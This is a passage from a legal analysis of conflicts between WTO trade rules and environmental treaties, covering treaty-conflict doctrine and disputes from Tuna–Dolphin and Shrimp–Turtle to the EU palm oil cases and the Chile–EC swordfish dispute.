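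So the conflict rules can help A against B, which had agreed to the ban and has a weak grievance, but not against C, which never agreed to it and is the country most likely to sue. If accommodation explains why countries in C's position have not sued, it must come from the general exceptions rather than from a rule that environmental treaties prevail.

Even between A and B, Article 30 is hard to apply, because lawyers need a date for each treaty. The Basel Convention dates from 1989 and the WTO treaty from 1994, so WTO rules seem to be later. But Basel's rules on mixed plastic took effect in 2021, and the text of the GATT goes back to 1947. Pauwelyn calls such agreements "continuing treaties", because their members keep amending, interpreting and reaffirming them. He shows that if dates alone decided, a WTO member that joined the UN climate convention in 1992 would have to put WTO rules first,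 while a member that joined it in 1997 would put the convention first, which nobody could have intended. He would presume that the later treaty prevails unless evidence shows that the parties wanted otherwise.

The best evidence of which treaty prevails is often the maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*). The GATT forbids import bans on almost any product, whereas the treaty between A and B concerns one chemical, so the treaty looks more specific. The Vienna Convention does not contain the maxim as a general rule, and Pauwelyn treats it as an inference about what governments probably meant. The maxim may not settle the dispute, because B's lawyers could reply that the GATT is the specific agreement on trade, while the treaty is a general scheme for managing a chemical. The argument works best when the treaty names the product and prescribes the ban, and works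 badly when the treaty only sets a goal such as lower emissions.

A and B could also use Article 41, which lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves if the treaty provides for such changes. If the treaty is silent, they may still do so as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights and is compatible with the purpose of the treaty as a whole. A and B might therefore agree to give up their GATT right to complain about each other's bans on the chemical, but they could not give up C's right to complain.

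Pauwelyn thinks most WTO duties suit this kind of side agreement, because those duties are promises between pairs of countries. If A stops buying the chemical from B, C still gets everything it is owed under the GATT. He contrasts this with a disarmament treaty, where each country's performance depends on everyone else's, so two members that excused each other would undermine the whole treaty. He adds that the WTO treaty regulates side agreements that liberalize trade further, such as free trade areas, but has no rule on side agreements that restrict it.

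Finally, Article 31(3)(c) applies to interpretation, before any conflict is found. It requires interpreters to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". A panel could therefore consult the chemical treaty when it decides what "necessary" means in the GATT's health exception. If A's ban then fits the exception, A needs no rule about which treaty prevails. Marceau and Pauwelyn think careful interpretation will remove most apparent conflicts. Whether A can use the article against C depends on who counts as "the parties", a question that became the main issue in the dispute over genetically modified crops.

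### May a panel apply an outside treaty?

Even if the treaty between A and B overrides the GATT under these rules, A still has to persuade a WTO panel to apply it. In 2001 two lawyers from the WTO secretariat's legal division, one of them on leave, published conflicting views in a personal capacity on whether a panel may do so. Both relied on the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), the WTO agreement that governs disputes.

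Pauwelyn separates the claims a panel may hear from the law it may use to decide them. Articles 1.1, 3.2, 7.1 and 11 of the DSU limit the claims to breaches of the WTO's own agreements, so nobody can sue at the WTO over a breach of the Basel Convention. But he finds nothing in the DSU that limits the law a panel may apply once a proper claim is before it. A could therefore plead the chemical treaty as a defence against B. If the treaty prevails under the conflict rules, the panel must decline to apply the GATT rule and B loses, even if none of the GATT's own exceptions covers the ban. The panel could not order B to obey the treaty. A cannot use this defence against C, because C never accepted the treaty.

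He draws an analogy to the litigation over the Lockerbie bombing. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) could hear Libya's claims only under a treaty on aviation security, but it still considered a UN Security Council resolution that Britain and the United States raised in their defence. He also relies on Article 11 of the DSU, which requires a panel to objectively assess the "applicability" of the WTO agreements, because a panel that ignored an outside rule could not know whether the WTO rule still applied.

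Joel Trachtman, an American trade scholar, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same text. He argued in 1999 that the DSU refers to the WTO agreements so often that it "would be odd if the members intended non-WTO law to be applicable". Pauwelyn, who quotes the passage, replies that a panel's standard terms of reference in practice mention only the provisions that the complainant cites, yet nobody infers from this that a panel must ignore the defendant's defences.

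Marceau relies mainly on Articles 3.2 and 19.2, under which panels and the Appellate Body cannot "add to or diminish" members' WTO rights and obligations. If a panel held that the chemical treaty had displaced the GATT, it would diminish B's rights. She argues that a panel should interpret the GATT in harmony with the treaty where it can. Where it cannot, A loses at the WTO but still owes its duties under the treaty. She also notes that Article 23 brings almost any dispute over a trade restriction to the WTO, even when another tribunal could hear part of it. A might then face two rulings and be unable to obey both.

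Pauwelyn answers that Articles 3.2 and 19.2 restrain judges, not governments. B diminished its own rights when it joined the chemical treaty, and the panel would only be recognising what B had done. He argues that if the drafters had wanted WTO law to prevail over all other treaties, they would hardly have put the rule at the end of a provision on interpretation in a technical annex. He also worries that the WTO could become a "safe haven" where governments escape promises they made elsewhere. This is the stronger half of his case, because if the panel ignored the chemical treaty, B would have a WTO remedy against conduct it had promised to accept.

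Another of his arguments is weaker. He imagines a WTO agreement on the slave trade and points out that a panel confined to WTO law would have to enforce it. But the ban on slavery voids any treaty that contradicts it, so a panel could refuse on the ground that the agreement was never valid. That would not show that a panel may let a waste treaty override the GATT, which is valid.

Horn and Mavroidis (2014), in *Multilateral environmental agreements in the WTO*, start from the fact that governments put their trade and environmental duties in separate treaties and wrote no general rules on how they fit together. They argue that WTO tribunals should give weight to this omission and not automatically treat environmental treaties as binding obligations, though tribunals could use them as sources of factual information.

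Pauwelyn bases his argument on the same silence but draws the opposite inference. In his view, existing law continues to apply unless a new treaty excludes it, just as a private contract need not list the statutes that govern it. He can cite the ICJ, which declined in 1989 to assume that a treaty had silently dispensed with an important rule of customary law.

The history of the 1990s offers some support to each side. In their 1992 free trade agreement, the United States, Canada and Mexico gave specific trade obligations under CITES and the Montreal Protocol priority over the agreement, provided that a government met those obligations by the reasonably available means least inconsistent with the agreement. Trade negotiators therefore knew how to write such a clause, but the WTO treaty does not contain one. It does protect other outside agreements, such as the existing conventions on intellectual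 property, which supports Horn and Mavroidis. However, the ministers who adopted the WTO treaty sent the environmental question to a committee. They may only have been postponing the decision, in which case the missing clause is poor evidence of what they wanted.

Using a treaty as evidence, as Norland did with the Basel Convention, is less disputed. Pauwelyn would allow this even against C, provided that C may rebut the evidence. Without that right, a group of beef-producing countries could sign a convention declaring hormone-treated beef harmful and use it to shut out everyone else's.

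### What the tribunals did

Early rulings were fairly open to outside law. In 2000 a panel in a dispute over Korean government contracts held that customary international law applies between WTO members unless the WTO agreements "contract out" of it. Pauwelyn lists many cases in which panels or the Appellate Body borrowed outside rules on matters such as the burden of proof and the right to private counsel. But most of these rules fill gaps in procedure, and borrowing them does not let a treaty override a trade duty.

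The closest case on Pauwelyn's list concerned Argentina, which defended a 3% tax on imports by citing an understanding with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that mentioned such a charge. In 1998 the Appellate Body examined the understanding and found no irreconcilable conflict with the GATT. It added that nothing in the WTO's agreements with the IMF would make Argentina's commitments to the Fund prevail. Pauwelyn is encouraged that the judges examined the document at all, when they could have dismissed it as foreign to WTO law. The gain is modest, since Argentina lost and the judges resolved the point with a WTO declaration that favoured the GATT.

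The Appellate Body was much less receptive in *Mexico–Soft Drinks* (2006). Mexico had put a 20% tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt sales of American corn syrup. It said the tax was a response to American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on sugar, and that the United States had blocked a NAFTA panel from hearing the matter. Mexico first asked the WTO panel to decline the case. The panel refused, and the Appellate Body agreed, citing Articles 3.2, 19.2 and 23 of the DSU, partly because declining would diminish the American right to a ruling.

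Mexico then invoked a GATT exception for measures needed to secure compliance with "laws or regulations". The Appellate Body held that these words cover a member's domestic law, including treaty rules that have become part of it, but not another country's duties under a treaty. Otherwise WTO judges would have to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA. A country that restricts trade to punish a breach of an environmental treaty would therefore struggle to use this exception. A has a somewhat better chance, because it could enact the chemical treaty at home and argue that its border checks enforce that law. But it would then have to show that the law itself is consistent with the GATT, which brings back the original problem.

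The Appellate Body went further in *Peru–Agricultural Products* (2015). Peru charged extra duties on rice, sugar, maize and milk when world prices fell, and Guatemala complained. Peru replied that a free trade agreement the two countries had signed allowed it to keep the system. The agreement was not yet in force, which weakened the argument. But the Appellate Body added that the WTO treaty has its own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements, and that these prevail over general rules such as Article 41 of the Vienna Convention.

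This is a serious setback for the idea that A and B can give up their GATT rights against each other by signing an environmental treaty. Its defenders could answer that the case concerned a free trade agreement, and that the GATT has a special article for those but none for environmental treaties. But the Appellate Body mentioned amendments and waivers, which suggests that it would expect A and B to seek permission from the whole WTO membership. No reported WTO ruling has accepted an environmental treaty as a free-standing defence. On the cases so far, a cautious lawyer would advise A to assume that Marceau is right about what panels will do, even if Pauwelyn is right about what the law of treaties implies.

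### EC–Biotech and the meaning of "the parties"

If outside treaties cannot override WTO rules, they matter mainly as aids to interpreting those rules. In the 1998 shrimp case, the Appellate Body used several environmental treaties, including some that not every WTO member had joined, to decide that sea turtles are an "exhaustible natural resource". It gave little explanation of why it could use them.

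The panel in *EC–Biotech* (2006) addressed this issue in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina against the European Union's delays in approving genetically modified crops and some member states' bans on them. The EU wanted the panel to read WTO rules in the light of the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Cartagena Protocol. None of the three complainants had ratified the protocol, and the United States had not ratified the convention either.

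The panel accepted that a treaty like the protocol is a "rule of international law" under Article 31(3)(c). But it read "the parties" as all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, in this case the entire WTO membership. This reading fits the Vienna Convention, which defines a "party" as a state that has consented to a treaty, not as a litigant. It also prevents a WTO rule from acquiring a new meaning for countries that had no say in it. The panel did not decide what should happen when every country in the dispute has joined the outside treaty but some other WTO members have not. *WTO and MEAs*, a blog post on the ruling, suggests that the panel was happy to avoid this question and expresses regret that there was no appeal.

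Under this reading, almost no treaty would qualify. The Basel Convention does not, because the United States stayed out. Even the Montreal Protocol arguably does not, because Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory but has not been able to join the protocol. Each new WTO member also adds another country that must have joined an outside treaty for that treaty to qualify. A study group of the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that helps develop international law, made this objection in its 2006 report on the fragmentation of international law. It warned that as treaties like the WTO agreements gained members, they would become more cut off from the rest of international law. It proposed that a tribunal should consult an outside treaty whenever both sides of the dispute have joined it.

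Marceau had reached a similar view in 2001. Under this view, a panel could use the chemical treaty in B's complaint against A, but not in C's. The EU would have done only a little better in its own case, because it could have cited the biodiversity convention against Canada and Argentina but not against the United States.

Under the study group's proposal, "necessary" could mean one thing between A and B and another between A and C. Pauwelyn would let A plead the treaty as a defence, but he rejects this approach to interpretation because it would threaten the uniformity of WTO law. He would instead count an outside treaty if it expresses an understanding that all WTO members at least tolerate, whether or not all of them have joined it. This test could explain the shrimp ruling. It could also help A against C, but only if C had tolerated the treaty's understanding of the GATT term, which C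 would presumably deny.

The *Biotech* panel did allow outside treaties a smaller role. It thought a tribunal could consult them, as it would a dictionary, for evidence of what ordinary words mean. The Appellate Body was more sympathetic to using outside treaties in 2011, in a dispute over subsidies to Airbus. It urged caution about treaties that some WTO members have not joined, but it also recognised the aim of keeping international law coherent and did not adopt the panel's strict test. In the *Peru* case in 2015, it worried, like Pauwelyn, that WTO provisions could mean different things for different members. Neither the strict reading nor the study group's alternative has become settled law.

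The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change alters this only slightly. The UN General Assembly had not asked about trade law, and advisory opinions do not bind states. The Court rejected the argument that the climate treaties, as the specific law, displace general rules on preventing environmental harm. It held that states have customary duties to protect the climate whether or not they have joined those treaties. These duties could matter under Article 31(3)(c), because a customary rule that binds every state satisfies even the *Biotech* test. A could cite such a duty against C. But the duty requires diligence and cooperation and does not prescribe an import ban. Citing it might strengthen an argument that climate protection is an important aim, which few WTO tribunals would have doubted anyway.

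### Savings clauses

Negotiators could avoid much of this argument by writing a savings clause. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, if a treaty specifies that it is subject to another treaty, the other treaty prevails. A clause by which a treaty gives way is therefore fairly reliable, but one that claims priority over future treaties is much less so, because the same governments can override it in a later agreement. The UN Charter is a special case.

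Many clauses fall between the two. The Convention on Biological Diversity leaves existing rights and obligations intact, except where their exercise would cause serious damage or a threat to biological diversity. A government that wanted to restrict trade would invoke the exception, and the exporting country would dispute it. The clause is useful because it defines their disagreement, but somebody still has to decide whether the exception applies.

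The preamble to the Cartagena Protocol settles even less. It contains a savings clause and a statement that the clause does not subordinate the protocol to other agreements. A tribunal that gave weight to both would still have to rely on Article 30, the specific-over-general maxim and the parties' supposed intentions, though the passages might at least encourage it to interpret the two treaties in harmony. The passages are weaker still because they are in the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not normally create duties.

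Even if A and B clearly agree in their treaty that it prevails over the GATT, C keeps whatever rights the GATT gives it against A, because C has not agreed to that clause.

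## Rulings on trade bans based on how goods are made

A country that never joined an environmental treaty keeps its GATT rights, so a government that turns away its goods has to defend itself under the general exceptions. Governments have repeatedly invoked those exceptions to defend environmental restrictions based on process and production methods. In the early 1990s two panels came close to ruling that all such restrictions were illegal, and that view persisted for many years.

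### Two identical cans

Bans based on how goods are made raise the question of whether a country may refuse an import because of its production method, even if no laboratory could distinguish it from a product the country accepts. For example, one can of yellowfin tuna may come from a crew that fishes with poles and lines, and another from a crew that chases a herd of dolphins with speedboats and closes a net around the whole group, because yellowfin in the eastern Pacific often swim beneath dolphins. The second method drowns some of the dolphins.

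Norland discriminates only if the cans are "like" products, in which case it needs an exception to justify treating one worse than the other. To decide whether products are alike, tribunals usually compare physical properties, end uses, consumers' perceptions and tariff classification, a list that goes back to a GATT working party on border taxes. The cans match on everything except possibly consumers' perceptions, which would make them unlike only if enough shoppers care about dolphins to treat them as different goods.

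Exporting countries have a good reason to want the cans treated as alike. If goods could count as different because of how they were made, an importing country could refuse shirts because the factory pays low wages, or steel because the exporter has no carbon tax. Exporters would then have to adopt the importer's laws to sell there. Environmentalists answer that the harm comes from how the tuna is caught. If Norland could ban poisonous tuna but not tuna caught in ways that kill dolphins, its purchases would help fund the killing.

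### Tuna–Dolphin: two rulings that never took effect

US law limited how many dolphins American tuna boats could kill. It also required a ban on tuna from any country whose fleet killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. After an environmental group won a court order in 1990, the US government applied the ban to Mexico, and Mexico complained under the GATT.

The United States argued that it was only enforcing a domestic rule at the border, which the note to Article III allows. The 1991 panel disagreed because it read the note as covering only rules about products as such, and a rule about how boats treat dolphins does not affect tuna as a product. The embargo was therefore an import ban under Article XI and needed an exception. The panel held that the exceptions for health and for natural resources did not reach animals outside the importing country's jurisdiction, since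 otherwise each country could dictate conservation policy to all its suppliers. It added that the United States had not tried hard enough to negotiate. It also objected to the formula, because Mexico could not know its permitted rate until the American fleet had finished fishing for the period.

The same panel accepted the American "dolphin-safe" label because tuna could be sold without it and any advantage it gave came from shoppers' choices.

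The European Economic Community and the Netherlands brought the next case because the United States also banned tuna from countries that bought it from embargoed fleets. The 1994 panel dropped the strict territorial limit and accepted that a government could have a policy of conserving dolphins on the high seas. But it found that the embargo could save dolphins only if other countries changed their policies, and held that a measure designed to force such changes did not qualify under either exception. This was nearly as restrictive as the 1991 ruling, since most trade measures aimed at how foreign goods are made work by giving foreigners a reason to change.

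GATT members never adopted either report, so neither was binding. In 1996 the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that unadopted reports have no legal status, though later panels may draw on their reasoning. The reports' political effect was much larger. In *Politics, Process and Principle*, McDonald (2007) writes that fifteen years of intense public and academic attention to trade and the environment began with the first ruling, which she calls "now-infamous".

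### Shrimp–Turtle: the aim accepted, the application faulted

Shrimp trawls also catch sea turtles, which drown in the nets. A turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch, lets most of them out. The United States required its own trawlers to use the devices, and a 1989 law banned shrimp from countries without a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The United States did not dispute that the ban was a restriction under Article XI, so the judges did not have to decide whether turtle-safe shrimp and ordinary shrimp are "like products".

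The 1998 panel ruled against the ban because it was the kind of measure that would undermine the trading system if every importer copied it. The Appellate Body rejected that reasoning. It observed that many measures covered by the general exceptions make market access depend on the exporting country's policies, and that excluding them all in advance would leave the exceptions with little use. This removed the main basis for the 1994 tuna ruling.

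The complainants argued that "exhaustible natural resources" meant minerals, since animals reproduce. The Appellate Body relied on environmental treaties to reject this. It noted that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Convention on Biological Diversity treat living things as resources, and that the preamble to the WTO agreement mentions sustainable development. It concluded that the phrase, though written in 1947, could include animals. To show that sea turtles were exhaustible, it cited CITES, which lists all seven species as threatened with extinction. All five countries in the dispute belonged to CITES, but the United States had ratified neither of the other two conventions.

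None of these treaties required the American ban. CITES restricts trade in turtles, not in shrimp caught in nets that drown turtles. The treaties helped the United States by widening the meaning of a word in the GATT, a much smaller role than the free-standing defence Pauwelyn wanted them to provide.

Many of the turtles swam far from American waters, but the Appellate Body declined to decide whether the exception has a territorial limit. It found only a "sufficient nexus" between these migratory, endangered animals and the United States, according to the passage quoted in the WTO's *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), the panel report in Malaysia's later case over palm oil.

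The ban still failed under the chapeau because of how the United States had applied it. The United States changed its rules without repealing the law, and only Malaysia challenged the revised version. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld it, the first time WTO judges had approved an import ban based on how foreign producers make their goods.

### What a government has to do after Shrimp–Turtle

Together, the two Appellate Body rulings are close to a set of instructions for a government that wants to restrict imports because of how they are made.

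A government imposing such a ban must make a serious effort to negotiate with all the affected states. The United States had concluded a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four Asian complainants. By 2001 it was working on an arrangement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. The judges held that this was enough even without a finished treaty, because otherwise any one country could veto the measure by refusing to sign. The scope of this duty is uncertain. In a 2005 dispute over online gambling, the Appellate Body held that the United States did not have to hold talks before its restrictions could count as necessary, since the outcome of talks can't be known in advance. The safer reading is that a government that negotiates with some exporting countries must make similar efforts with the others.

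It must also treat exporters equally in practical matters. Under the first version of the American rules, Caribbean and western Atlantic countries had three years to adopt the devices, while the Asian exporters had about four months and received less technical help.

A third fault was rigidity. American officials in effect demanded that other countries adopt the same programme that American trawlers followed, whatever their own conditions, and they refused shrimp from boats that used the devices if the boats' home country was not certified. The revised rules accepted any comparably effective programme and let in properly caught shrimp from uncertified countries.

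Finally, the procedure must be fair. Countries that applied for certification had no formal hearing, received no written reasons when they failed, and could not appeal. The Appellate Body treated these defects as part of what makes discrimination "arbitrary".

A ban required by a widely accepted environmental treaty should do well on negotiation, because governments have already negotiated the treaty and outsiders can usually join. It may do worse on flexibility. The Montreal Protocol exempts outsiders that meet its controls, which is very close to the "comparable in effectiveness" test, but the Basel Convention has no such exemption for non-parties with good waste laws. If the United States challenged a refusal under Basel, it could cite the judges' criticism of its own shrimp rules.

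### A label and a ban on sealskins

Mexico revived the tuna dispute in 2008. Its tuna could now be sold in the United States but could not carry the "dolphin-safe" label, which American law denied to any tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins. Large American retailers would not stock tuna without the label. Mexican boats set nets on dolphins under an international agreement that required independent observers on board and capped dolphin deaths. The United States also belonged to this agreement, but its labeling rule was stricter.

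Mexico sued mainly under the TBT Agreement. The Appellate Body held in 2012 that the dolphin-safe label was a mandatory technical regulation, even though nobody had to use it, because American law allowed no other way to make that claim. It also found that the harm to Mexican tuna did not stem exclusively from a "legitimate regulatory distinction", because the rules were not even-handed. They addressed the danger from setting nets on dolphins in the eastern Pacific but not the danger from other fishing methods elsewhere, so tuna caught elsewhere could carry the label even if dolphins had died in the catch.

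Mexico also argued that the agreement's own, more lenient definition was an international standard that the United States should have followed. The Appellate Body disagreed because other countries could join the agreement only by invitation. For treaty drafters, this means that a small group of states cannot write a standard for everyone else under the TBT Agreement if it controls who may join the group.

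The United States tightened its documentation rules for tuna from other oceans in 2013 and lost again in 2015. Arbitrators then allowed Mexico to retaliate by about $163 million a year. The Appellate Body accepted a further revision in December 2018. Throughout the decade of litigation, the United States kept its basic rule that tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins cannot carry the dolphin-safe label.

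The next important ruling concerned the European Union's 2009 ban on seal products. Legislators wanted to stop the sale of products from cruelly killed seals. The ban exempted products of traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, and small sales from hunts that managed fish stocks. Canada and Norway complained that nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified under the Inuit exemption while most of theirs did not.

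In 2014 the Appellate Body found that the EU's scheme for seal products breached Article I, but that the ban could still be necessary to protect public morals. As with the shrimp ban, the problem was how the rules were applied. The EU had not explained why cruelty mattered less in Inuit hunts, the wording of the Inuit exemption could have let commercial hunts qualify, and the EU had done much more to help Greenland's Inuit use the exemption than to help Canada's. In 2015 the EU removed the fish-stock exemption and made the Inuit exemption depend partly on animal welfare.

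This ruling widened the range of aims that can justify trade restrictions based on how goods are made. A government may refuse sealskins because its citizens find the killing repugnant, even if the skins are harmless to buyers and the species is not endangered.

### Palm oil: deforestation that nobody can see in the fuel

The EU wants renewable energy to supply at least 14% of its transport fuel by 2030, with no more than seven percentage points coming from food and feed crops. The disputed rule deals with indirect land-use change. When a farmer sells a crop for fuel instead of food, someone else may clear a forest to grow the missing food, and the resulting emissions can cancel the fuel's climate benefit. The EU therefore capped the contribution of any crop that expands heavily onto carbon-rich land and planned to phase it out by 2030. Only palm oil met that definition. Suppliers could still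 sell palm biodiesel, but it stopped counting toward the targets, and there was almost no demand for fuel that didn't count.

Malaysia and Indonesia complained separately. The panel in Malaysia's case issued its report in March 2024. The Jakarta Post's *WTO backs EU in deforestation case against Malaysia* (2024) calls that report the WTO's first ruling related to deforestation.

The EU argued that its rule could not restrict trade in biofuels because the EU had created the market for them. The panel replied that, by this logic, a government could cut the permitted share to zero without restricting trade.

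In judging whether the fuels were "like" products, the main technical difference was the temperature at which wax crystals in the fuel block a filter, about 12°C for palm biodiesel, −7°C for rapeseed and −4°C for soybean. Pure palm biodiesel therefore works poorly in cold winters. But suppliers sell blends, and the panel found the three fuels to be "nearly perfect substitutes" in warmer climates. It also noted that the EU's own anti-dumping investigations had concluded that palm biodiesel competes with European biodiesel. The EU had used that competition to justify extra duties, which made it harder to argue that the fuels were not alike.

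The EU argued that drivers would reject palm fuel if they knew it was in the tank, and that several oil companies were already dropping it. The panel was willing to consider evidence about consumers but found this evidence unconvincing. The companies' announcements mentioned sustainability only in general terms and came after the regulations, so the companies may have been responding to the law rather than to customers. The panel found the fuels to be like products. It said that making them from different crops could matter only if that affected competition between the finished fuels.

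The EU did better on the territorial reach of its rule. Colombia, a third party, argued that the general exceptions in Article XX have an implied territorial limit, and Malaysia recommended this argument to the panel. The panel noted that the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health expressly covers only risks within a member's own territory, while Article XX and the TBT Agreement contain no such wording. It found a sufficient nexus with the EU because climate change is global. It added that the EU was regulating its own demand for fuel, not foreign emissions.

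The panel also accepted a fair amount of scientific uncertainty. Nobody can observe indirect land-use change in a particular field, and estimates of its size vary widely. The panel asked only whether the EU had a reasonable basis to conclude that more demand for crop-based fuel raises the risk of such change, and found that it did. *Biofuelling Up*, an article on the two disputes, argues that the panels were notably receptive to the distinctive features of climate change. This seems right about risk and territory, but on likeness the panel treated palm biodiesel much as it would have treated any other fuel.

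The panel's conclusions follow the pattern of the shrimp and seal cases. The rule discriminated against palm fuel under Articles I and III but qualified under both the health exception and the natural-resources exception. It failed under the chapeau because the EU had not reviewed its data on time and because the scheme meant to let low-risk palm oil through had serious defects. Malaysia did not prove that the rule was an import restriction under Article XI. The EU also lost on procedure because it had not notified other members of its draft rules or given them a chance to comment. A French tax break that excluded palm fuel failed for similar reasons.

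One of the three panelists dissented on the central issue, arguing that the cap did not have an exclusively legitimate objective and was a disguised restriction on trade.

Indonesia's case ended in much the same way. Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation, dates the panel's report to 10 January 2025 and its adoption to 24 February. An agency story in The Jakarta Post, *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025), presented the ruling as a win for the EU, with some faults in how it had prepared and administered its policy. Nine days later the paper's *RI victory in CPO case at WTO may mean little in practice* (2025) reported that Indonesia was claiming victory because the panel had found discrimination against its fuel. Both accounts are accurate, because the EU could keep its policy but had to repair the parts that kept out palm oil without good reason.

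Indonesia was not satisfied with the EU's changes and in March 2026 asked to retaliate by between $2.8 billion and $5.6 billion a year. The WTO referred the amount to an arbitrator, according to Swissinfo's *Indonesia solicita a OMC medidas compensatorias de la UE*. The EU objected to the amount and said that Indonesia had not followed the proper principles and procedures, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026). The EU amended its rules on 10 April and told the WTO in May that it now complied, EEAS reports.

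### Does WTO law forbid measures based on production methods?

WTO tribunals have allowed some trade measures based on how goods are made. The Appellate Body upheld the revised shrimp ban in 2001 and the revised tuna label in 2018. In the seal and palm oil cases, the tribunals accepted the EU's aims and required it to change only the details.

In all of these disputes, the complainant showed that the measure, at least in its original form, discriminated or restricted trade, and the defendant then had to justify it. No reported ruling has found that physically identical goods are not "like products" because they were made differently. A government that regulates production methods abroad should therefore expect to carry the burden of proof and to redesign its measure at least once.

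Scholars disagree about whether trade law should distinguish between products and the processes used to make them. The law professors Robert Howse and Donald Regan argued in 2000 that the GATT's text does not support the distinction, and that a rule which treats domestic and foreign producers alike is not discriminatory merely because it concerns processes. John Jackson, one of the founders of trade law as an academic field, thought the distinction useful because without it there was no obvious limit on process-based restrictions. The tribunals have taken neither position, but allow process-based measures under the exceptions and use the chapeau to reject abusive ones. This addresses much of Jackson's concern without accepting Howse and Regan's argument. Some exporting governments still want a firmer barrier to process-based measures, as Colombia's argument in the palm oil case shows.

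Whether the two cans are "like" products is therefore still open in theory. The palm oil panel accepted that a government could show, with good surveys or sales data, that consumers treat two goods as different because of how they were produced. Norland would have a decent chance with tuna, since many shoppers look for dolphin-safe labels, and a much worse one with an ingredient that nobody notices. It is odd that a ban's legality might depend on how well people read labels, because a government may have more reason to act against a harm that consumers ignore than against one they already avoid.

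It is also unclear whether the TBT Agreement applies to a ban that involves no label and is based on how a product is made, such as whether dolphins were killed. The agreement's definition of a technical regulation covers product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods". In the seal case, the Appellate Body held that the ban did not set product characteristics, and declined to decide whether it set related production methods. The palm oil panel found that being made from a particular crop is itself a characteristic of the fuel, so it did not need to decide that question either.

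It is also unclear how far a country can regulate conduct outside its borders. Turtles migrate through American waters and greenhouse gases mix in the global atmosphere, so a nexus was easy to find. It would be harder to find one with a foreign tannery that pollutes only a local river, or a foreign company that trains an AI model in a way Norland thinks reckless. Norland could draw on the seal case and argue that its own citizens' moral concern is the nexus. The Appellate Body did not rule on that argument, because Canada and Norway had agreed that there was a sufficient nexus in that dispute. If a tribunal did accept it, the territorial limit would restrict very little, because almost any foreign practice offends someone. I expect a tribunal to avoid the question for as long as it can.

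### Why the rulings are a poor sample

In all these cases, a government had designed the measure itself. Treaties played only a minor part in the disputes, and in the tuna label case the relevant treaty helped the complainant more than the defendant. The rulings therefore bear on treaty-required bans only by inference. Since the United States successfully defended a shrimp ban that no treaty required, a party to the Montreal Protocol should find a ban required by that treaty easier to defend. But the United States won only after rewriting its rules to fit other countries' circumstances, and a party bound by a strict treaty clause may be unable to do that without the other parties' consent.

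Governments also choose which cases to bring, and they tend to sue when the lost trade is large and they expect to win. The string of defeats for environmental measures is therefore weak evidence of how an average measure would fare. McDonald observes that developing countries have become more willing to challenge the environmental and health rules of richer ones, which changes the mix of cases even when the law stays the same. She adds that exporters can challenge environmental laws before a trade tribunal, while environmental groups and ministries have no equivalent place to challenge the effects of trade rules.

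A ruling also binds only the parties to the dispute. The Appellate Body expected panels to follow its interpretations unless they had cogent reasons not to, but the United States rejected that view. In the palm oil case the United States argued, again as a third party, that the "exclusively" test from the tuna label dispute has no basis in the TBT Agreement's text. Another panel could agree with that argument or with the dissenting panelist, and while the Appellate Body is not sitting, nobody could reconcile that panel's report with the earlier ones.

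## A case study: the Chile–EC swordfish dispute before two tribunals

Only trade tribunals heard the disputes over tuna, shrimp, sealskins and palm oil, but a dispute over swordfish in 2000 went to two tribunals at once. The European Community (EC), the part of the European Union that then handled trade and fisheries, complained to the WTO that Chile was blocking trade. Chile began a case against the EC under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), alleging that it had failed to conserve the fish. Both sides had joined the WTO and UNCLOS, so neither could claim that it had never agreed to the rules the other invoked, as the United States can about the Basel Convention.

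### The closed ports

Chile controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from its coast, but swordfish migrate between the zone and the high seas. Spanish boats caught them just outside the zone, and Chile feared this would deplete the stock inside it. Chile had no authority over Spanish boats on the high seas, but it controlled the most convenient ports. Its fisheries law, consolidated in 1991, barred Chilean and foreign boats from landing swordfish caught in breach of Chilean conservation rules, and applied those rules to waters bordering the zone. In October 1999, Decree 598 extended the rules to the whole high seas.

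The Spanish boat owners' association had complained to Brussels in May 1998. In its *Commission Decision of 5 April 2000* (2000), the European Commission found that the ban forced boats to make a trip of at least six days to other countries' ports and cut them off from the Chilean airports that could fly fresh fish to the United States. The Commission also worried that having fewer boats in the area would weaken the EC's position in future talks on managing the fishery. Capdevila (2000), in *Chile and EU caught in dispute over swordfish*, counted only six boats in the fleet.

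The EC began its WTO case in April 2000, and Chile started an arbitration under UNCLOS that summer. On 12 December the WTO agreed to set up a panel. That month the two sides also agreed to replace the arbitration with a special chamber of five judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg. ITLOS formed the chamber on 20 December.

### One ban, two sets of questions

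At the WTO, the EC relied on Article XI of the GATT and on Article V, which guarantees goods free passage through a member's territory to another country. It needed Article V because much of the fish was bound for the United States. Stoll and Vöneky (2002), in *The Swordfish Case*, see hardly any doubt that the ban breached these rules, so Chile would have had to justify it under the general exceptions.

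Chile had a decent case under paragraph (g), on exhaustible natural resources, which had included living creatures since the shrimp ruling. Chile's nexus with the swordfish was closer than the American nexus with sea turtles, since part of the stock lived in Chile's own zone, and Chile put similar restrictions on its own boats. Chile was more vulnerable under the chapeau. The Commission, citing the shrimp ruling, argued that Chile had been negotiating a South Pacific fisheries agreement since 1997 but had never seriously tried to reach an arrangement with the EC. Chile could point to the ten years of consultations and diplomatic notes between the two sides, and the joint technical commission, that Orellana (2001) describes in *The EU and Chile Suspend the Swordfish Case Proceedings at the WTO*. Whether that amounted to a serious effort would probably have decided the case.

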